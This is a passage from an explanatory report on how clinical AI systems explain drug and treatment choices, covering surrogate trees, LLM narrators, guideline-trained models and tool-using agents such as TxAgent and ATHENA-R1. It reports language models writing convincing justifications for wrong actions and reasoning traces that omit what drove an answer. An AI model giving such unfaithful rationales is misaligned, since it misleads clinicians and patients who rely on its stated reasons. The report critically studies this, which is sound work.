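Here xᵢ is the record of patient i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. For numerical outputs, researchers often instead report R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

Suppose a neural network recommends antibiotics for 1,000 women with bladder infections, and the antibiotic tree from the first example serves as its surrogate. They agree on 900 women, so fidelity is 90%. Each of the other 100 women gets the network's drug along with a path that leads to a different drug. These invented figures show where the disagreements might fall:

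| Tree's recommendation | Women | Network agrees | Fidelity in the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin | 700 | 679 | 97% |
| Trimethoprim | 180 | 153 | 85% |
| Pivmecillinam | 90 | 56 | 62% |
| Fosfomycin | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The 67-year-old woman with poor kidney function and a penicillin allergy is in the fosfomycin leaf, where the path more likely than not gives reasons for a drug that the network didn't choose. For this reason, *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning over decision trees, uses the fidelity of each leaf, which is an estimate of how likely the black box is to give the same output as the tree for patients in that leaf.

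Software can compare the two outputs and withhold the path when they differ, but it can't detect when the network and the tree agree for different reasons. Imagine that every woman over 75 in the records has an eGFR below 45 and every younger woman has a higher one. A network that switches drugs at age 75 and a tree that switches at an eGFR of 45 would agree on all of them. Fidelity would be 100%, yet every path would give the wrong reason, citing kidney function when the network had used age. Nobody would find out until the software was used on a patient such as an 80-year-old woman with healthy kidneys, for whom the two models would disagree.

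A surrogate can also have high fidelity without matching the black box's advantage over simpler models. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found this in some surrogates for neural networks that predict numbers, using general rather than prescribing data. Several surrogates predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

### Surrogate trees for heart failure drugs

Santana, Katayama and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, applied the method to data from four randomized trials of four different drugs. The patients had a form of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat.

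For each trial, the team first modeled how much patients would improve regardless of treatment. They then used a second model to find facts about patients that changed the difference between drug and placebo. This model predicted each patient's treatment effect as β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ is a fact about the patient and βⱼ is how much that fact raises or lowers the benefit. A sum with dozens of terms is hard to use at the bedside, so the team fitted a decision tree to the predicted effects, with at most three questions per path and at least 5% of patients in each leaf.

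| Drug | Tree's first question | R² | Agreement on higher or lower benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone | Diabetes | 0.665 | 78.8% |
| Isosorbide mononitrate | Insulin use | 0.642 | 82.3% |
| Inorganic nitrite | Blood urea nitrogen | 0.587 | 77.6% |
| Sildenafil | Edema or diabetes | 0.540 | 80.6% |

The tree puts about one patient in five in the opposite benefit group from the model. This matters for spironolactone because, on a quality-of-life questionnaire, patients in the model's higher-benefit group did 2.4 points better on the drug than on placebo, while those in its lower-benefit group did 4.8 points worse. The agreement figures appear to come from the patients used to fit the trees, so agreement could be lower for new patients.

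Even when the tree and the model agree, the tree's path can be a wrong explanation of the model's prediction. In the spironolactone model, a creatinine clearance (another measure of kidney function) below 30 ml/minute raises the predicted benefit. The tree's only cut-off for clearance is 71.9, and falling below it leads to the leaf with the worst predicted harm. A patient with diabetes who takes oral diabetes drugs and has a clearance of 25 would see poor kidney function given as a reason against spironolactone. The model also has a term for clearance as a continuous measure, which may have the opposite effect, but a three-question path can't show how the two terms combine.

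The paper's text gives edema (swelling from fluid) as the first question in the sildenafil tree, but the caption under the tree gives diabetes. The paper also lists diabetes among the variables with no weight in the sildenafil model, so if the caption is right, every path in the tree starts with a variable the model didn't use. A surrogate can make this mistake because it can match the model's output using variables that only correlate with the ones the model uses.

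Santana and colleagues don't intend the trees to replace the model, although they also describe them as rules for choosing treatment at the bedside. If a clinic did prescribe from a tree, the tree's paths would faithfully explain the clinic's prescriptions. But the 7.2-point gap between the two groups is evidence for the model's way of dividing patients. The tree divides them differently, so it would need its own test.

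### Language models as narrators

A language model can write a paragraph in place of a path. Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, describe a system that chooses among no treatment, fluids, vasopressors and both. It works in four steps:

1. A reinforcement-learning agent, trained on intensive-care records and synthetic data, proposes a treatment.
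2. Two other models, XGBoost (a sum of many small decision trees) and TabNet (a neural network for tables), estimate the probability of each treatment. If either one gives fluids or vasopressors a probability above a set threshold, that treatment replaces the agent's proposal.
3. The software combines the patient's state and the chosen treatment into a search query and retrieves related passages from a sepsis knowledge base.
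4. A language model, Llama 3.2-Vision, gets the state, the treatment and the passages, and writes a rationale.

The language model gets no information about how the first two steps chose the treatment. It doesn't receive the probabilities or any record that XGBoost overruled the agent, so its explanation can't report the override.

Kumar and colleagues print two sample rationales and call them clinically sound, but they did not test whether either was faithful. One attributes a choice of vasopressors to low blood pressure and raised lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. This is medically reasonable, and the agent's training did reward safe values of both. However, lactate is not on the paper's list of XGBoost's most influential variables, which starts with oxygen saturation and platelets and also includes hours since admission and ethnicity. The list covers all patients, so it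 doesn't prove the rationale wrong for this one. But if ethnicity had changed the decision, nothing available to the language model would have shown it.

A narrator of this kind can produce an equally fluent explanation for a wrong treatment. It is prompted to explain why the treatment was chosen, which implies that there was a good reason. The search query includes the treatment, so the search tends to return passages about it. Most patients' records also contain something that supports almost any option. Suppose the antibiotic system wrongly picked nitrofurantoin for the 67-year-old woman. A narrator could truthfully write that nitrofurantoin is a first-choice drug for bladder infections and that her lack of fever makes a kidney infection less likely, without mentioning her eGFR of 38.

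*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) reports a test of three older language models on 20 cases each in which a power-grid controller had taken a wrong action. The prompt assumed the action was right, and the models justified it in 80% to 95% of cases. A second model explaining the sepsis system's recommendations would have to explain many doubtful ones. The system's overall accuracy was 83%, but its precision for fluids was only 0.50, so half of its fluid recommendations counted as errors.

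### Giving the narrator a table of attributions

Many systems give the second model information about the decision, usually feature attributions, which divide a prediction among its inputs. A popular method called SHAP is based on Shapley values, which add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and a reference prediction. If the reference risk is 30% and the patient's is 42%, the attributions might be +15 percentage points for a memory score and −3 for age.

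*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) tested how well language models narrate such tables. The task was to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov started with people who had complete records and hid their brain scans, spinal fluid results and genetic tests in every combination. Four language models then wrote 51,200 reports on 40 of these people.

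When three small open-weight models wrote reports from a free-form prompt, 57% of a sample of the reports contained at least one direction error, such as saying that a factor raised the risk when the table showed that it lowered the risk. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, made only two such errors in 4,228 statements.

But the table itself can give credit to tests whose results are missing. The prediction model replaces a missing result with a substitute, such as an average value, and the attribution method credits the substitute. A narrator that repeats the table can then cite a scan the patient never had. On average, 12% to 23% of the total attribution went to tests whose results the model didn't have, depending on how it handled the gaps.

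The table also leaves out whether ordering a missing test would change the prediction, which a doctor would want to know. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got this right in only 17% of its claims with the free-form prompt, and in 6% when the prompt named the missing tests. A fixed template raised the figure to 82%. Checking each claim against the prediction model and sending back the wrong ones for revision raised it to 99.9%, but that check required restoring the hidden results, which a clinic can't do for a test it hasn't run.

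### Adding retrieved medical knowledge

*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) combines attributions with retrieval. The system predicts diabetes but doesn't recommend treatment. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) makes the prediction, and a method called LIME explains it.

LIME makes many small changes to one patient's data, runs the black box on each altered version, and fits a simple surrogate model to the results. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines the explanation as the model g that minimizes L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g matches the black box f among cases close to the patient, πₓ defines "close", and Ω penalizes complexity in g.

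A language model with access to a medical reference collection can then rewrite the LIME output in plain language. Unlike the sepsis narrator, it starts from an estimate of what influenced the random forest's prediction. But the same language model also predicts diabetes from the patient's data and gives reasons for its prediction. The version that Mannocci and colleagues tested shows those reasons whenever the two predictions match. A doctor would then see the random forest's prediction alongside the language model's reasons for its own prediction.

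The team tested the predictions but not the explanations. The random forest was right in 75% of cases and the language model in 71%, and they agreed in 82%. Because there were only two possible answers, both must have been right in about 64% of cases and both wrong in about 18%. When the two agreed, the prediction was therefore right about 78% of the time, only slightly more often than the random forest's 75% overall, and about one in five of the explanations shown would support a wrong prediction.

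Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, did score their explanations, for a system that predicts death in hospital from acute heart failure. Their language model gets SHAP values, the patient's notes, medical terminology and thresholds from the heart failure literature. A second language model compared the resulting narratives with plain text versions of the SHAP values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

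| Quality | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |

The narratives were much more convincing but barely more faithful. A language model assigned the scores, so they don't show how doctors would respond. The prompt also barred the narrator from mentioning SHAP or the model's internal mechanics, which makes it harder for readers to tell which statements describe the prediction model and which come from the notes or the literature. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried a smaller model as the narrator, some of its texts wrongly stated that the patient was receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine.

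### When a second model is useful

A prescriber can still weigh a narrator's text as a medical argument, and retrieved references make its claims easier to check.

Second models are better suited to auditing, where the reader has time to test each claim. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed, in each of 24 models that predict death or disability after a stroke, and mixed in eight models without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 by sending them made-up patients and examining the predictions, which the sepsis narrator could not do.

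The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A purpose-built script found all 24 flaws, but its programmers knew what kinds to look for. The language model had a hint too, because its prompt named the three types of problem to report. It also wrote surrogate formulas that reproduced the models' outputs with an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's formula. Its formulas had a median of 128 terms and the analyst's had 42, so both are too long for a doctor who wants a quick reason.

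The audits also produced many false alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these described something real but small, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. An auditor can sort through these reports by running more queries, without patient outcomes, but a prescriber with a patient waiting doesn't have time to do that.

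## Language models that write reasons for a drug choice

The language model in the sepsis system explained treatments that other models had chosen. When a single language model both recommends the drug and writes the reasons, the reasons can come first and influence the recommendation. Developers have mainly trained such models either to follow the decision paths in clinical guidelines or to look up evidence, such as drug labels, before answering.

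Either way, a doctor gets reasons she can check against a guideline or a drug label. But neither kind of training rewards the model for reporting what determined its choice, and the published tests mostly measure whether the answers are right and the reasons are convincing.

### From guidelines to training questions

Shen and colleagues trained MedGuideX, a version of the open language model Qwen3.5-9B, on questions generated from guidelines. They started with 37,970 documents and kept 841 from American sources. Another language model, GPT-5.4, extracted 4,750 possible recommendations. The team kept the 3,796 that tied a concrete action to stated conditions, and GPT-5.4 built a decision tree for each. After further automatic checks, 2,793 trees remained as working code.

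Running the code for a patient gives an exact decision path:

π(X) = (a₁, a₂, …, aₖ)

Here π is a path, not a policy. X is the patient's data, and each a is 1 if the condition checked is true and 0 if it is false. In the antibiotic tree, the 67-year-old woman with a bladder infection has the path (0, 1, 1), which leads to fosfomycin.

To make each of the 4,963 factual questions, a program generates a fictional patient and runs the code to get the recommended action. GPT-5.4 then writes out the path as step-by-step reasoning.

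Another 5,028 questions are counterfactual. Each one hides a fact about the patient, changes a different fact, and asks what the guideline would then recommend. Here is how one could look for the antibiotic tree:

- **Shown:** her eGFR is 38 and she has a penicillin allergy.
- **Hidden:** whether she took trimethoprim in the past three months.
- **Original recommendation:** fosfomycin.
- **Change:** she has no penicillin allergy.

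The model has to answer in three steps:

1. **Abduction.** It works out the hidden fact. If she hadn't taken trimethoprim recently, the tree would have recommended trimethoprim. It recommended fosfomycin, so she must have taken it.
2. **Intervention.** It removes the allergy and keeps everything else the same, including the fact it has just inferred.
3. **Prediction.** It follows the tree again. Her eGFR is below 45, she took trimethoprim recently and she has no allergy, so the answer is pivmecillinam.

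A model that had merely learned to associate poor kidney function with fosfomycin would get this wrong.

Some of the questions don't contain enough information to infer the hidden fact. Suppose the hidden fact is whether a woman who hasn't taken trimethoprim has an allergy, and the change lowers her eGFR from 60 to 38. The recommendation switches from nitrofurantoin to trimethoprim whether or not she is allergic, so the switch doesn't reveal her allergy status. Shen and colleagues found this problem in 1,123 of the 4,623 questions with a yes-or-no hidden fact. The final answers were still correct, but the training text gave one of the two possible values anyway, so about a quarter of these examples trained the model to state a fact about a patient that it couldn't infer from the question.

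The code can also misstate the guideline. One guideline on urine samples from children recommends using a catheter when a reliable clean-catch sample isn't available, but the code could recommend both methods. Correcting this error would change the reference answers to four of the rule's six counterfactual questions. Shen and colleagues found the error in a targeted check of one rule, so the check doesn't show how common such errors are.

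Once trained, MedGuideX doesn't run any of this code. It writes text that resembles a decision path, but its recommendation doesn't have to follow from that text, as it would in a real decision tree.

### Rewarding the answer or the reasons

The training had two stages. In the first, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the worked answers to both kinds of question. The second used reinforcement learning on the factual questions only. The model wrote 24 responses to each question, and the algorithm made the higher-scoring ones more likely. A response scored 1 if its final action matched the output of the code, 0 if it didn't, and −1 if it broke the required format.

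The format required reasons before the answer, but the score didn't depend on what the reasons were, so a response that reached the right action through faulty reasoning got full marks.

Shen and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of scoring the reasons too. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, they added a reward from GPT-5.4 mini, which judged whether the reasoning was consistent with the most relevant guideline recommendation. Accuracy fell on all four of the paper's main benchmarks, from an average of 58.85% to 56.15%.

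| Benchmark | Task | Before training | Reward for the answer | Added reward for the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCaseReasoning | Diagnosis from published case reports | 32.7% | 41.4% | 37.7% |
| MedQA | Multiple-choice exam questions | 73.2% | 80.1% | 75.7% |
| MIMIC-CDM-FI | Diagnosis among four abdominal diseases | 81.6% | 85.2% | 83.4% |
| ER-Reason | Diagnosis in an emergency department | 25.7% | 28.7% | 27.8% |

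This result is limited evidence against rewarding reasons, because Shen and colleagues tried only one judge and one way of combining the rewards. When a question had no guideline identifier, the software picked the guideline by counting shared words, so the judge may sometimes have rewarded agreement with the wrong guideline. The benchmarks measure diagnosis and general medical knowledge, and none focuses on choosing drugs. Most importantly, the comparison covers only the accuracy of the answers, so it doesn't show whether the reasons improved. A hospital might gladly give up 2.7 points of accuracy if the reasons were much better.

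Other ways of using guidelines helped little or lowered scores on the same benchmarks. Giving the untrained model relevant guideline passages raised its average by only 0.8 points, and training it on raw guideline text lowered the average by 4.8 points. The worst method had the model write a small decision tree for each case, which a program then followed. The tree's paths would have been the easiest to check, but the method's average was 13.1 points lower than the untrained model's.

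### Right actions with unsupported reasons

The test on 300 decisions from unseen guidelines more closely matches treatment decisions, though it also includes other kinds of medical action. Each prompt included the guideline passage and all the relevant facts about the patient, so the test didn't require recall, but MedGuideX still got nearly a third of the actions wrong.

The decisions came from 100 cases, each in three versions. One was the original, one changed a single fact that should have altered the recommended action, and one changed a single fact that should not have. Shen and colleagues compared MedGuideX with the untrained model and with a model trained on the same questions but with answers that GPT-5.4 wrote directly from the guideline text, without running code.

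| Model | Correct actions | Correct both before and after an edit that changes the action | Paths that support the correct action (two graders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 58.7% | 35% | 51.8%, 50.2% |
| Trained on directly written answers | 64.3% | 41% | 55.3%, 55.7% |
| MedGuideX | 68.3% | 51% | 58.9%, 60.1% |

Training on code improved the results in every column. But the share of correct actions that came with adequate reasons (the last column divided by the first) was between 86% and 88% for all three models. MedGuideX chose the correct action more often than the others, but its correct actions were no more likely to come with adequate reasons. One would expect this from a reward that depends only on the answer.

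The edits also show that MedGuideX does not apply rules reliably. In nearly half of the pairs where changing one fact should have changed the action, it got at least one of the two actions wrong.

GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the cases for this test, supplied the correct actions and was one of the two graders of the written paths. A medical expert reviewed 50 of its verdicts on the paths and agreed with 47, but the paper doesn't describe a similar check of the correct actions.

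Shen and colleagues also asked two physicians to compare MedGuideX's rationales for diagnoses, rather than treatments, with those of GPT-5. The physicians made 40 comparisons over 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They preferred MedGuideX for completeness in 36 comparisons and GPT-5 in three. They also preferred MedGuideX for validity of reasoning, by 23 to 6, and for conciseness, by 17 to 16.

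These counts don't fairly compare the models, because the researchers deliberately chose cases where MedGuideX's rationale looked good. For example, its rationale had to cover at least as many of the reference reasoning steps as GPT-5's. The physicians also rated "evidence faithfulness" (17 to 3, with 20 ties), but this meant whether a rationale stuck to the facts of the case, not whether it described how the model reached its diagnosis.

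### Reasons learned from prescriptions

Hospital records, which contain real drug choices, are another source of training examples. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *MediRec*, used the records of 3,190 patients at a Chinese hospital to train and test a language model that recommends which drugs a patient should take home.

For each training record, a larger model wrote a rationale in four parts: a summary of the patient, an analysis of what needed treatment, an explanation of each prescribed drug, and an overview of the whole plan. Doctors had already chosen the drugs, and the larger model justified their choices without access to their reasons. The smaller model learned to imitate these justifications.

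Reinforcement learning then used this reward:

R = (1.5 × F1 + 1.5 × Jaccard + format) / 4

Jaccard is the number of drugs on both the model's list and the doctors' list, divided by the number on at least one of the lists. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's drugs that doctors prescribed and the share of the doctors' drugs that the model recommended. If both lists have six drugs and four match, the Jaccard score is 4/8 = 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The format score checks that the four parts are present, but no part of the reward depends on whether the reasons are true.

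A version of the model trained to output only the drug list had an F1 of 0.573. Training the model to write reasons as well lowered the score to 0.561, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.581. The lists averaged about six drugs, so the final model typically matched three or four of them. Li and colleagues don't report a version with reinforcement learning but no reasons, so these results don't show whether writing reasons helped or hurt the final score.

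In the third part of the paper's sample rationale, each entry names the drug before explaining it, so only the earlier parts could have influenced the choice. The rationale also lists better blood sugar control as a goal because the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, is 6.2% and "still requires optimization". Many guidelines aim for about 7%, so 6.2% would normally count as good control. His fasting blood sugar was high, which would have been a better reason for the same treatment.

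### Looking up the evidence first

A language model's training data can't cover drugs approved after its training ended, but an agent, which is a language model that can use other software, can look them up. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TxAgent*, built an agent with 211 tools for answering drug questions. Each tool is a small program that queries a database, such as the labels of drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe* (Gao, Noori and colleagues, June 2026) introduced TxAgent's successor, ATHENA-R1, which has 212 tools.

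Both agents work in a loop. At step i, the model reads the question and everything gathered so far, then writes a thought Tᵢ about what information is missing and one or more tool calls Cᵢ. The software runs the calls, returns the results Eᵢ and adds all three to the trace. The loop repeats until the model writes an answer. There are too many tools to describe in one prompt, so the model can also call a search tool to find the ones relevant to the current step.

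In one of the TxAgent paper's examples, a patient who takes Prozac for depression is considering Xolremdi for WHIM syndrome, a rare immune disorder. The trace goes roughly like this:

| What is missing | What the agent looks up | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| What Xolremdi treats and when to avoid it | Its indications and contraindications | It treats WHIM syndrome, but patients shouldn't combine it with drugs that depend on the enzyme CYP2D6 for removal from the body |
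| Whether this applies to Prozac | Prozac's drug interactions | CYP2D6 breaks down Prozac, and Prozac also inhibits CYP2D6 |
| Nothing | | The agent advises against the combination |

A pharmacist can check each row. The agent also gives a specific reason, which is that Xolremdi blocks the enzyme, so Prozac could build up in the body. But the paper's discussion gives a different reason for the same example, that Prozac alters how the body processes Xolremdi. The advice is the same in both places, and a reader without the trace could not tell which reason the agent gave.

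The loop can recover from a failed search. For a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy who didn't want steroids, TxAgent found ten drugs for the disease and picked out Duvyzat as suitable. Its first query about use in children returned nothing relevant, so TxAgent searched for another tool and used it to confirm that the drug was approved for patients aged six and older.

### Learning what to look up

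People can't write enough example traces to train such an agent, so Gao and colleagues had other language models write them for TxAgent. The models produced 85,340 traces with 281,695 tool calls. One model solved each question step by step, with hints from a helper model that had access to the correct answer and an explanation of it. TxAgent therefore learned to search from examples steered towards a known answer, whereas a doctor usually looks up a drug label before she has made her decision.

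ATHENA-R1 learned from a dataset of the same size and then went through reinforcement learning with live tools. Gao and colleagues rewarded six things:

- a correct answer
- a valid output format
- gathering evidence
- reasoning over several steps
- tool queries grounded in the available information
- not repeating itself

These rewards encourage thorough research, and the training worked by that standard, since ATHENA-R1 used tools on every treatment question in the tests. But none of the six rewards depends on whether the evidence changed the answer. An agent that settled on a drug immediately and then looked up its label could earn most of the reward earned by one that chose the drug because of the label.

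### Five benchmarks and an open book

Both agents took five tests based on FDA documents for drugs approved in 2024, which the researchers had left out of the training data.

| Benchmark | Questions | Task |
|---|---|---|
| DrugPC | 3,168 | Facts about drugs, from dosage and safety to storage |
| BrandPC | 3,168 | The same questions with brand names |
| GenericPC | 3,168 | The same questions with generic names |
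| DescriptionPC | 626 | Questions that describe a drug without naming it |
| TreatmentPC | 456 | Choosing a drug for a patient with a particular constraint, such as pregnancy or another medicine |

Only TreatmentPC is mainly about choosing a treatment. ATHENA-R1 scored 82.9% on it and GPT-5 scored 72.2%. On DrugPC, ATHENA-R1 scored 94.7% and GPT-5 scored 76.9%. The models wrote their answers without seeing the options, and GPT-5 then matched each answer to one of four or five options for scoring.

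GPT-5 answered from memory, while ATHENA-R1 could look up the kind of FDA drug label from which the researchers had written the questions. To make the comparison fairer, Gao and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the same tools on TreatmentPC. When the tools were optional, GPT-5 used them on only 1% of questions and scored 66.9%. When it had to use at least one tool per question, it scored 70.2%, still slightly below its score without tools. Access to the labels was therefore not enough, and ATHENA-R1's training in how to use them made a difference. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which might use the tools better.

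ATHENA-R1's TreatmentPC score also depended on the scoring method, falling from 82.9% to 74.8% when the agent matched its own free answers to the options. Its predecessor, TxAgent, scored 75.0% in 2025 by the same method, so ATHENA-R1 was no better at choosing treatments by this measure, despite the added reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did raise ATHENA-R1's score from 66.5% at its earlier stage to 74.8%, but the two agents started from different language models.

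### Experts liked the traces more than the answers

Gao and colleagues also had ATHENA-R1 judged by experts from 28 rare disease organizations, including clinicians, researchers and patient advocates. Twenty-three of them did 110 evaluations, comparing two responses to a treatment case each time, each with its reasoning, without being told which model had written which. They also rated each response from 1 to 5.

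| Criterion | Preferred ATHENA-R1 | ATHENA-R1's average rating | Other models' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability of the reasoning | 95.5% | 4.67 | 1.54 |
| Helpfulness of the rationale | 94.5% | 4.58 | 1.65 |
| Completeness | 66.4% | 3.88 | 2.46 |
| Agreement with clinical consensus | 59.1% | 4.18 | 2.76 |
| Accuracy | 58.2% | 3.99 | 2.82 |

The experts preferred ATHENA-R1 on every criterion, and by far the most on how it presented its reasoning. They usually compared it with Qwen3-8B, the small model the team had built it from. This comparison is a sensible way to measure what the tools and training added, but it gives little evidence of how ATHENA-R1 compares with the best models available. The blinding may also have been weak, because a response full of database lookups is easy to recognize.

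Three physicians then rated ATHENA-R1's advice on three real hospital cases, which show that such ratings can miss errors. One patient with severe asthma had just had a heart attack, and the question was which beta-blocker to give her. Some of these heart drugs can narrow the airways. ATHENA-R1 correctly ruled out propranolol for this reason and recommended metoprolol, bisoprolol or carvedilol as having favorable profiles in asthma. But carvedilol, like propranolol, acts on the airways, and its US label lists bronchial asthma as a contraindication.

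In this response, an agent designed to consult drug labels recommended a drug against its label. Two of the physicians gave the response average ratings of 4.75 and 4.38 out of 5, and the third gave it 2.17, but all three gave it at least 4 for task success.

In another case, ATHENA-R1 drew a weak reason from a genuine label. A 67-year-old man with reduced kidney function had just had heart surgery, and his doctors wanted to know which ACE inhibitor, a type of blood pressure drug, he could take. ATHENA-R1 chose enalapril over lisinopril, which he had taken before. It cited enalapril's label, which described reversible effects on kidney tests and listed no specific contraindication for chronic kidney disease, and said kidney problems and high potassium were reported more often for lisinopril. But both drugs belong to the same class and share these risks. Differences between their labels may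 reflect how the manufacturers ran their trials or wrote the text, and can't replace a direct comparison of the drugs.

### What a tool trace proves

TxAgent's traces show less than Gao and Zitnik (2025) claimed when they wrote, in an announcement also titled *TxAgent*, that the traces allow users "to see exactly how each decision is made".

Software runs the tools, so a complete log is good evidence that the agent requested a particular label and received its text before answering. An ordinary citation is weaker evidence, because a language model can write one from memory or add it to an answer it has already given. Even if the cited document exists and supports the claim, the model may not have retrieved it for this patient.

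The log has to include the original tool results, though, because TxAgent's language model summarizes long ones, keeping what seems relevant to its current reasoning step. If that step concerns pregnancy, the summary could omit a warning about kidney function. A doctor who saw only the summary would wrongly conclude that the label contained no such warning.

A log shows that the label was available to the model, but not that the label determined the choice. Two agents could each look up the labels for nitrofurantoin, trimethoprim, pivmecillinam and fosfomycin for the 67-year-old woman, recommend fosfomycin, and leave identical traces, even if one compared the labels with her record and the other always recommends fosfomycin for older women, whatever the labels contain, because that was the pattern in its training data.

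Experiments on TxAgent show that lookups and written thoughts do matter on average. The scores below are for TreatmentPC in its multiple-choice form.

| Version of TxAgent | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 86.8% |
| Language models invent the tool results | 67.1% or 74.8%, depending on the model |
| Only a tenth of the tools | 71.7% |
| Only one reasoning step | 73.5% |
| Trained without written thoughts | 64.9% |

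The row with invented results is the most informative because the agent still went through the steps of looking things up, and its traces would have looked much the same, but accuracy fell by at least 12 points. The real content of the labels must therefore have affected many answers.

The label may have made no difference to many other answers. With only one step, which Gao and colleagues equate with answering directly, TxAgent was still right on 73.5% of questions. The complete version was right on 86.8%, so both versions must have answered at least 60% of the questions correctly (73.5 + 86.8 − 100). The trace alone can't show whether the agent used the label in those cases or whether the label only confirmed what it would have recommended anyway.

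Accuracy fell by more than 20 points without the written thoughts, so it clearly helped to train the model to write them. But the thoughts may still not show how the model chose a drug. Writing can help a model in ways that the words don't describe, and experiments on other language models have found chains of thought that left out what drove the answer.

DescriptionPC provides more direct evidence that right answers can follow from wrong lookups. TxAgent had to identify a drug from its description and then answer a question about it. It chose the right answer 90.4% of the time, but did so and also named a matching drug only 56.5% of the time. So in about a third of the questions, it answered correctly without naming a matching drug. Any label it consulted under the wrong name would have been a poor explanation for that answer.

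A trace also omits anything the agent didn't consider. In another example, a patient had high blood pressure and second-degree AV block, a fault in the heart's electrical signaling. TxAgent retrieved ten drugs for high blood pressure, found that two were unsuitable for people with AV block, and presented the others as options. The trace shows why TxAgent rejected those two drugs, but not why the database returned only those ten of the many drugs for high blood pressure. A better choice might have been among the drugs that the database didn't return.

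Sometimes the written reasons leave out the step that settled the choice. TheraAgent (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a system for treatment planning, writes up to ten drafts of a plan, each with its reasoning. A separate module called TheraJudge scores every draft for qualities such as completeness and safety, and the system outputs the highest-scoring of the last few. TheraAgent writes the reasoning for each draft before TheraJudge scores it, so the reasoning can't show why the system chose that draft over the others. To see why, a doctor would need TheraJudge's scores and comments on all the competing drafts.

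Researchers can test whether a label determined a choice by changing the label and running the agent again. They could edit the nitrofurantoin label to allow the drug at an eGFR of 38, change nothing else, and see whether the agent still rejected nitrofurantoin because of the woman's kidneys. If it did, the label in its trace was not the real reason.

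## Agents whose recorded decisions serve as the explanation

TxAgent's trace does not show whether a drug label determined the choice, because the step from evidence to answer happens inside the language model. Some developers have moved that step into ordinary software. A model still reads the patient's record, but it outputs only probabilities or logical statements, and fixed rules turn these into the decision. Like a decision path, a log of the probabilities and rules is then faithful because the logged steps are the computation that produced the decision. But the log covers only what the software did, so it is less useful the more the model's output had already determined the decision.

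### A probability for every option

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Decision2Care, an agent that writes no text, for emergency and intensive-care patients. Its two parts are a decision model, which answers multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions with probabilities, and a controller, which is ordinary software that acts on the answers.

For a question q with K options, asked about a patient in state s, the model returns a probability for each option oₖ:

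pₖ = P(oₖ | s, q), with p₁ + … + p_K = 1

The controller carries out the most probable option. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether to order a particular blood test now, the model returns one probability, and the controller acts if it is at least 0.5.

The model makes a diagnosis in rounds, starting with the patient's history. In each round, it assigns a probability to every available action: examining the patient, checking vital signs, ordering laboratory tests or a scan, reviewing home medicines, or making a final diagnosis. The controller runs the most likely action, adds the result to the record and queries the model again. Once the most likely action is "final diagnosis", the controller uses further queries to work down the standard tree of diagnosis codes to a single code. Cases took an average of 233 queries, and the median time per case was 2.2 seconds.

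One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after surgeons had removed the gallbladder. From the history alone, the model gave cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder) a probability of 0.89, even though the patient no longer had a gallbladder. It gave the correct diagnosis, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), a probability of 0.05. That probability rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and to 0.96 after a chest scan.

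Those disease probabilities are easy to follow, but the controller never used them. Bao and colleagues got them by asking an extra question at each saved state. The controller acted on the probabilities of the next actions and, at the end, of the diagnosis codes. The two sets of probabilities can disagree. After the work-up, the true disease ranked first in the answers to the extra question in 93.3% of cases, while the coded diagnosis was right in 86.5%. A reviewer who wants to know why the agent ordered the chest scan should therefore look at the action probabilities.

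### An antibiotic order in three attempts

After the diagnosis, Decision2Care scores each of 42 categories of medicine on whether it is indicated. For each category that scores at least 0.5, it chooses a regimen and then a dose, route and frequency. It then checks the order against the patient's allergies, kidney function, bleeding risk and home medicines. If a check flags a drug, the controller removes that drug from the options and has the system choose another regimen, at most twice.

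A patient with appendicitis had a recorded allergy to cefaclor, an antibiotic of the cephalosporin family. The log of the order runs like this:

| Attempt | Regimen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metronidazole with ceftriaxone | The allergy check flags ceftriaxone |
| 2 | A regimen containing cefazolin | The allergy check flags cefazolin |
| 3 | Metronidazole with ciprofloxacin | Passes the allergy and kidney checks |

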